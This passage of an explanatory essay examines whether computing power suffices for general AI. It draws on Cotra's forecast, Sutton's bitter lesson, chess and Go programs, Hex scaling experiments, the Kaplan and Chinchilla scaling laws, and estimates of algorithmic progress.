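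Cotra had already acknowledged in her report that AI might come from a completely different method, but she argued that the estimate would still be useful. Once developers can afford one workable method, they will probably use either that method or a cheaper one, so the cost of the known method is a rough upper limit. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or testing might delay it, and to underestimate that chance in the long term, when someone might have found another method.

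Yudkowsky answered that a method sets an upper limit on the computing needed only if it works. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3. According to Alexander, the scaling trends had mostly held by early 2026, which counts against that guess. But developers had also added new techniques, including letting models use more compute on each answer, so the improvements don't show what scaling the GPT-3 design alone would have achieved. Yudkowsky is right that estimating how much computing a method needs cannot establish that it will work. Cotra's argument is still stronger than Moravec's, because it at least names a method that people can test by scaling it up.

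### How the forecast fared

In his retrospective, Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the central role of computing power but considers her median date about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Epoch's measurements with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas the measured rate was about 200 per cent.

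With Epoch's figures, effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. The forecast covers about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. The median forecast from Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of how much less computing newer methods needed to match an image-recognition system from 2012. Alexander explains that progress is slower on such easy targets, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements, than on the hardest current tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities like the rate of algorithmic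 progress.

The retrospective is less informative about the anchors themselves. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the one based on a human brain planning over hours to days would barely change the result. He leaves open whether the weighted average worked as intended or was lucky. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Cotra got the hard part, estimating how much compute general AI would need, seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced its anchors with his own estimates.

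Nobody can measure how much computing general intelligence requires until somebody builds a system that meets the definition, so the dispute about the anchors remains open. The measured growth rates support only the first part of Cotra's picture, that effective compute would rise steadily and AI would improve with it. Better algorithms account for a factor of 3 in the 10.7.

### What "enough in principle" is worth

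Levin's and Hutter's results show that if a program for general intelligence exists, a machine can match it without further insight, given enough time. The human brain is good evidence that such a program exists, unless the brain depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, as the physicist Roger Penrose has argued. The results are therefore a reply to the view that intelligence requires something other than calculation, but they give almost no guidance on whether a machine that we could build would be powerful enough.

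Evolution's estimated budget of 10^41 operations is about 2^136. With that budget, Levin search could get no further than programs of about 136 bits, the length of 17 typed characters, even if each program needed only one step. If the estimate is right, evolution produced human intelligence with roughly the same budget. It could do so because it kept partial successes and built on them, while Levin search discards every program that fails.

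So the same amount of computing can be far too little for one method and enough for another, and an estimate of "enough" is useful only for a particular method. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, draw a similar lesson from practice. They write that merely adding compute to brute-force search fails on almost every problem, including chess, except toy ones, and that breakthroughs have come from making the search more efficient.

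## Chess, Go and the bitter lesson

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a reward for success. One of its founders, Richard Sutton, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit computing power have been the most effective in seventy years of AI research, "by a large margin". His argument has four steps:

1. Computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades.
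2. Researchers usually plan as though the compute available to them will stay the same. On that assumption, human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a program, so they build it in.
3. This helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available. The built-in knowledge then stops helping or even gets in the way, because it makes the program harder to scale.
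4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a method that can use the extra compute. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can do so without limit: search and learning.

He concludes that researchers should build programs that can discover knowledge, rather than build the knowledge in. His evidence comes from four fields. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Chess and Go are his easiest examples to check, because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear.

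### Deep Blue

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies, in which each move by one player is called a ply. An evaluation function scores every position at the bottom of the tree. The program then works back up, assuming that each side picks its best move.

Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the result. Suppose a chess program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the opponent's best reply. It then considers move B and finds that the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing. It can ignore all the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A. Skipping them never changes the program's choice, whereas a heuristic that drops unpromising moves might discard the best one.

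The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it always starts with the best move, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, so it can look almost twice as far ahead.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Khan's *AlphaGo* puts the number of legal moves at about 35 per turn in chess and 250 in Go. The table shows how many plies ahead a program could search in three minutes at Deep Blue's speed and at 1,000 times that speed.

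| Search | Plies at Deep Blue's speed | Plies at 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, blind | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Chess, alpha-beta with ideal ordering | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Go, blind | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Go, alpha-beta with ideal ordering | 8.6 | 11.1 |

In chess, the faster machine lets a blind search look two plies (one move by each player) further ahead. Ideal pruning lets the original machine look more than six plies further, and a blind search would need a computer 9 billion times faster to match that. Real programs order their moves less well than ideal pruning requires, but they also search promising lines more deeply than others.

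Deep Blue's speed came from 480 special-purpose chips. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) says each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, but calls speed "secondary". The designers cared more about fitting the whole chess program, including a detailed evaluation function, onto one chip. They tried to include every rule for judging positions that they could find in chess books, and added others to deal with known weaknesses of computer players. During the 1997 match, they changed the weights of some positional features between games.

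Sutton describes Deep Blue's victory as a win for massive search over methods that relied on human understanding of chess. Deep Blue did search far more than its predecessors, but its evaluation function also contained a great deal of human understanding. Nobody ran the same hardware with a crude evaluation function against Kasparov, so we can't tell from the match how much each contributed.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tries to separate the effects of computing power and better methods across the history of computer chess. It compares programs' ratings with the computing power they used, and attributes all but 12 per cent of the variation to computing power rather than other causes, such as better algorithms. This probably gives computing power too much credit, because methods and machines improved over the same decades, so a program on a faster computer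 usually had better methods too.

### Why the same approach failed in Go

A computer beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute that a fixed sum buys grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. At that rate, the same money bought about 2,200 times as much compute in 2016 as in 1997. In Go, that increase lets a blind search look 1.4 plies further ahead.

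Positions were also much harder to evaluate in Go than in chess. Adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning a chess game. But Go stones are all alike, and their worth depends on how they connect with and surround one another. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, nobody managed to write successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn them.

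The first big improvement in Go programs was Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006. It plays a position out to the end many times with partly random moves, counts the wins, and spends more time on moves that have done well so far. Go programs then reached the level of an advanced amateur, though only on a small 9 × 9 board.

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with two neural networks:

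- The policy network gives each legal move a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts from about 30 million examples, then improved by playing against itself.
- The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from games that the policy network had played against itself.

DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* explain that the policy network reduces the breadth of the search and the value network reduces its depth. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million in a minute. With 250 choices at every turn, 3.6 million positions cover fewer than three plies. If the policy network left only five moves worth considering, they would cover more than nine. The value network removes the need to play on to the end of the game, which may be more than a hundred moves away.

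Silver (2016) reports that even without looking ahead, AlphaGo's networks played as well as the best Monte Carlo programs. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, 4–1 in March 2016.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, that AlphaGo was "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, a much older program that learned backgammon by reinforcement learning, though he added that AlphaGo's search also contained a new idea. If he is right, the basic method for learning a game existed long before there was enough compute to apply it to Go. That is good evidence that compute drives progress, but AlphaGo also needed methods that researchers invented after TD-Gammon.

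### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaGo still learned from human games. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

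1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which favours moves that have a high p, have led to good positions and have had few visits so far.
2. The share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. The end of the game gives the true result, z.
3. The program adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters.

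The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the game ended in a win, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, which then improves the next search.

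DeepMind used the same settings for AlphaZero in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except that it scaled some random noise to the number of legal moves. An earlier self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, had relied on the rules of Go being the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the newer program did not use this symmetry and still won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. They also give the results of its 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

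| | AlphaZero | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | about 60,000 | about 60 million |
| Hardware | 44 processor cores and 4 TPUs | 44 processor cores |
| Evaluation | learned by self-play | features designed by people |
| Games won | 155 | 6 |

The other 839 games were draws. According to chess24, AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, though it lost with a thirtieth. With a tenth of the time, it made better decisions than Stockfish while searching 10,000 times fewer positions.

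Positions per second are a poor measure of compute, however. Evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's weighted features, and AlphaZero ran its network on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Before the match, it had also trained on chess for nine hours using 5,000 TPUs, mostly to generate games, VentureBeat reports. The four TPUs used in the match would have needed about 15 months to generate the same games.

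AlphaZero replaced human knowledge with training compute, as Sutton would predict. Its search also improved more than Stockfish's when both had more time per move, according to the 2017 paper. Similarly, in Fichte and colleagues' experiment, newer SAT solvers gained more from a faster computer than older ones did.

AlphaZero did not have general intelligence in the sense defined earlier. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Patel made the same point to Sutton about MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, quoting the philosopher Toby Ord's description of it as a general framework for training specialised intelligences. Sutton answered that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for all the games, and that the idea of reinforcement learning did not rule out such an agent.

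### Training compute and inference compute in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he could also measure how far the snapshots were from perfect play.

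Jones used Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players' scores. He found that:

- Ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points, until play is nearly perfect. A program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three.
- Each increase of one in the width of the board multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.
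- Ten times as much training compute allows a program to use about 15 times less inference compute and play equally well, until it no longer looks ahead at all.

Suppose a program searches a tree of 512 positions before each move. With ten times the training, it could play as well by searching about 34, and with a hundred times the training, two or three. But a tenfold increase in training reduces total compute only if the original program would have used at least about ten times as much compute on playing as on training.

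The second result shows how much learning can reduce the combinatorial explosion. Going from a 9 × 9 to a 10 × 10 board adds 19 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token. That multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^19, or more than a billion, while the training compute needed for perfect play grows only sevenfold. This growth is still exponential. If compute kept growing sevenfold with each step up to 19 × 19, the size of a full Go board, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much training compute as on the 9 × 9 board. Jones tested only much smaller boards.

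Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight, but the curves were smooth. He compares them to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times in three, so more compute in Hex may just mean more strategies to choose from, though Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so the trend is not limited to Hex.

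These experiments come close to directly testing whether compute is enough in practice, because Jones kept the training method fixed while varying the compute and the size of the network. Compute was enough in Hex, once researchers had invented AlphaZero. But Hex is a favourable case, because a program can play any number of games against itself and the rules always determine who won.

### Brooks's reply

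The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay about a week later with *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in a different place. People design the network and the training procedure, collect and label the examples, and build special chips to run the trained network.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images when he wrote. Its designers arranged the connections so that it treats an object the same way anywhere in the picture. Brooks thinks learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more compute. AlphaZero has the same kind of network, and Silver and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that it suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board. So although AlphaZero was given only the rules, it still benefited from a human idea about space.

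Brooks also thinks some of the knowledge that neural networks lack would be worth building in. One network misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light.

Brooks is right that human design moved rather than disappeared, but he does not show that people have to do as much of it as before. Stockfish's rules about pawn structure are useless in Go, whereas AlphaZero's design worked for three games with almost no changes. Sutton's essay is compatible with general design ideas like AlphaZero's, and he mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems still use.

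Brooks's point about cost is harder to answer. Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation, but Brooks reported that progress on individual chips was slowing and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the newest networks. Computation has kept getting cheaper, but Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that, on a logarithmic scale, about 70 per cent of the growth in compute over the past decade came from spending more money, so falling prices alone would have given researchers much less compute.

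### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, writes that these models have proved the lesson much truer than Sutton would have dared to imagine. Scaling laws for language, which relate a model's error to its compute, seem to support this view.

Sutton himself is less sure. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to run out of such text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Language models would then be another example of the approach his essay warns against.

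He also objects that predicting text gives a model no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the reward shows when a program is wrong. A language model learns what a person would say, but an ordinary conversation contains no signal of whether that was the right thing to say.

Patel replied that imitation could be a starting point, because a model that has learned from human text sometimes gets difficult problems right, and reinforcement learning can then reward those successes. He cited a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system looking for a mathematical proof can have a goal, but thought learning how the physical world behaves was a very different problem. He said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers became attached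 to it.

The history of Go supports both of them. AlphaGo started from human games and beat Lee Sedol, as Patel's argument would suggest. Programs that learned entirely from self-play then overtook it, as Sutton's argument would suggest. But self-play works when practice is unlimited and success can be determined with certainty. Few tasks outside games meet both conditions, although formal proof comes close because a checker can confirm success. Where practice is slow or the result is unclear, starting from human knowledge may be the only practical way to get any successes to learn from.

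Sutton also came closer to Brooks by conceding that researchers deserve the credit when a network performs well in situations that differ from its training, because they tried different designs until one worked. He knew of very few automatic techniques for producing this kind of generalisation, and none that modern deep learning uses. If he is right, generalisation, the ability that matters most for general intelligence, still depends on human design.

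### What the essay claims

Sutton's essay does not claim that more compute is enough by itself. In his account of speech recognition, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Compute was a main driver of progress in both chess and Go, but people also had to find methods that could use it. Chess needed alpha-beta pruning as well as fast chips, and Go needed learned heuristics and a different kind of search.

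The essay also gives no way to predict when the next method will arrive. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an empirical observation about seventy years of research and need not hold for the next seventy.

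## Language models and the share of progress due to computing power

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that a suitably general network will keep gaining abilities if developers give it more parameters (adjustable numbers), more text and more training compute. If that is right, researchers already have most of the ideas they need to build general intelligence, and compute is nearly enough in practice.

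Gwern made the best-known argument that computing power alone can produce general intelligence in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3. A network first reduces its errors by learning which words are common, and then grammar. The errors that remain are harder to correct. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in a text it has never seen, for example, a network has to multiply. Gwern argued that a network under enough pressure to predict well would learn to reason, because nothing else would reduce the remaining errors.

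### Kaplan's power law

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next in the text, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute as well as possible between a larger network and longer training, the loss L followed a simple formula:

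L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The fit held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network made little difference. Making it much wider and shallower, with the same number of parameters, changed the loss by only a few per cent.

Ten times as much compute (C) lowers the loss by 11 per cent. To halve the loss, C has to grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at fourfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes ten years. Better hardware alone, improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, would take 34 years.

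Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where the loss would be about 1.7. They suggested that a transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in its text, though they thought the FLOP figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. By September 2025, the largest known training run had used more than 500 times that many FLOP. The formulas contradicted each other because the training recipe added text so slowly as computing power grew, and that part of the recipe turned out to be wrong.

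### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make their model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd, because in Kaplan's fits the loss fell faster with extra data than with extra parameters. Kaplan and colleagues favored larger models because they learn more from each token. Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

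Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should mean about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because most of their models were very small. They had also used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training adjusts the network, for runs of every length, and this made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

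Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, which means giving the right token a probability of about 18 per cent on average. The second term is the error from having a finite network, and the third is the error from training it on a finite amount of text.

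To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from finite text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests, and because it was smaller, it took less compute to run. The improvement came from an idea about how to use the training compute.

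The irreducible term also changes the calculation for halving the loss, because no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.69. With the published constants, halving the part above 1.69 takes about 90 times as much compute. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, found that the published formula fits the reconstructed data poorly. Later experiments have given a smaller exponent, about 0.093 instead of 0.154, which raises the required increase to about 1,700 times. The rule that model size and training text should grow together is more secure, because Hoffmann and colleagues also reached it by two methods that do not use the formula.

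The corrected recipe requires a lot of text. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with one trillion parameters needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 292 trillion. Text may therefore replace compute as the main constraint.

### Loss and reasoning

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and that researchers would have to check whether a lower loss led to better results on useful tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues made one such check possible by reporting results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25 per cent.

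| Subject | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-school government and politics | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Logical fallacies | 72.4 | 80.4 |
| High-school mathematics | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| College mathematics | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Formal logic | 35.7 | 33.3 |

Chinchilla averaged more than seven points higher than Gopher but did slightly worse in formal logic and college mathematics. Those two exams have only about a hundred questions each, so the lower scores may be due to chance. Even so, both models scored well in politics and not far above guessing in logic.

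The loss is an average over every token, and few tokens take careful reasoning to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer on those tokens from 10 to 90 per cent. Its reasoning would be much better, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.002, far less than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The loss could fall by the same amount if the model got slightly better at predicting common phrases. So Gwern may be right that reasoning reduces the loss, but the loss can fall a long way for other reasons first. Researchers can use scaling laws to predict how low a model's loss will be, but they need separate tests to find out what the model can do.

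### Separating compute from algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure how much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from compute. They collected results for 231 models on three standard text datasets and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula, replacing N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data. These effective quantities grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real ones stay the same, and that growth is their measure of algorithmic progress.

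"Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew by a factor of about a million over the same period. The product of the two factors is about 22 billion, and growth in training compute accounts for 58 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

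Their other method was to calculate Shapley values, which means adding the factors to the formula in every possible order and averaging how much each one reduces the error. This attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The share due to scale rose over time, from 67 per cent between a 2012 network and a 2018 transformer to 93 per cent between that transformer and GPT-3.

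These are the best figures in favour of compute as the main driver, but they rest on weak data. Ho and colleagues never observed even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain between two real models. Better methods and bigger machines also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The analysis covers only text prediction, leaves out later training, and counts better training text as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the efficiency gain may come from better data, and that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

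Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Genewein and colleagues give the resulting estimate as about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing about fourfold.

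The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Taking the median of the trends lowers the estimate from 60× to 16× per year, and the author forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. A commenter objected that developers may have tuned later models to the tests, which would inflate the result.

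The table shows what each figure would imply if training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 57% |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 50% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 44% |
| MIRI's forecast | 20 times | 32% |
| MIRI, ends of the interval | 2 to 200 times | 67% to 21% |

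Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the choice of performance target alone can change an estimate about tenfold. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so newer methods seem to have added little. The same method would need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes newer methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

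### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total was below 100.

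They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla correction, whose benefit also depends on scale, multiplies this by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. So 88 per cent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from two innovations that have far less benefit when compute is small.

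This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most gains in efficiency came from many small changes. The evidence is direct and experimental, but the largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 depend on extending the curves a very long way. Researchers have also spent much less effort scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference. The 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is still 6.5 times the total.

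If the benefit of an algorithm depends on compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of this. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In the example below, A and T both start at 10 and both rise to 1,000.

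| Change | Capability |
|---|---|
| None | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| More compute only | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 |
| Both | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 |

If the compute comes first, it multiplies capability by 100, and the algorithms then multiply it by another 100. If the algorithms come first, they have no effect on their own, and the compute then appears to account for the whole factor of 10,000. Compute gets half the credit in the first case and all of it in the second. Shapley values average the two and give compute three quarters of the credit, but that split is a convention, and neither factor alone could have produced more than a hundredth of the result.

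The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that grow larger every year but all use the same methods, one of which halves the compute needed. These models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The comparison with an LSTM therefore counts a gain from building larger models as algorithmic progress.

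Computing power does not explain all of the progress. The invention of the transformer also mattered. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an LSTM at the scale of 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a transformer. But researchers need large machines to discover such methods as well as to use them, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have chosen to develop methods that suit large machines because they expected to have them.

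### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In the simplest account of scaling, each better model uses more training compute than the last. OpenAI's models followed this pattern for years. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new generation of GPT had been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then improves its answers, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

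Scaling still worked for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from having ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and finds that it did at least as well as the trend predicted. The Llama 3 models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. Methods hardly changed in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect scale. But developers had found cheaper ways to get a better model than scaling up pre-training. Epoch's data analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as a disaster because the company thought a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding.

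GPT-5 is therefore evidence against treating the size of the training run as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence against compute in general, since rewarding a model for solving problems and letting it reason at length before it answers also take compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute, though with much higher inference costs. The episode is also a difficulty for the claim that existing methods are enough, because the best use of OpenAI's compute in 2025 depended on a method that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 did not cover. But Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, since a developer that finds a better way to train a small model will eventually apply it to a large one.

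### For more scale and for new ideas

Amodei co-wrote the paper by Kaplan and colleagues and has defended scaling ever since. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, he wrote that more training gives smoothly better results across a wide range of mental tasks. Better algorithms make each level of ability cheaper, but he thinks companies spend the savings on a more capable model because greater intelligence is worth so much to them. He added that developers occasionally change what they are scaling, as they did when they began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. His position is less extreme than the claim that compute alone is enough, because he expects new methods to arrive often enough for progress to continue.

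Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as a large model gets from text. He also argues that a model that produces one token at a time has no separate way to plan by predicting the results of its actions. He wants systems that learn to make such predictions from video and other sensory data. His objections concern the kind of data and the design of the network, so making a text model larger would not address them.

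Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding, and that they measure how well models predict words rather than how well they understand. He recommends combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. He was right about what the scaling laws measure, as the MMLU results show. The title now looks wrong, because language models improved a great deal after he wrote the article. Some of that improvement came from letting models run programs and use other tools, which is close to what he recommended.

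Ilya Sutskever's doubts are the most interesting because he co-founded OpenAI and led much of its early work on scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. Pre-training had given companies a safe way to turn money into better models, but the supply of text is limited. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. A model may do brilliantly in programming contests, but when a user asks it to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

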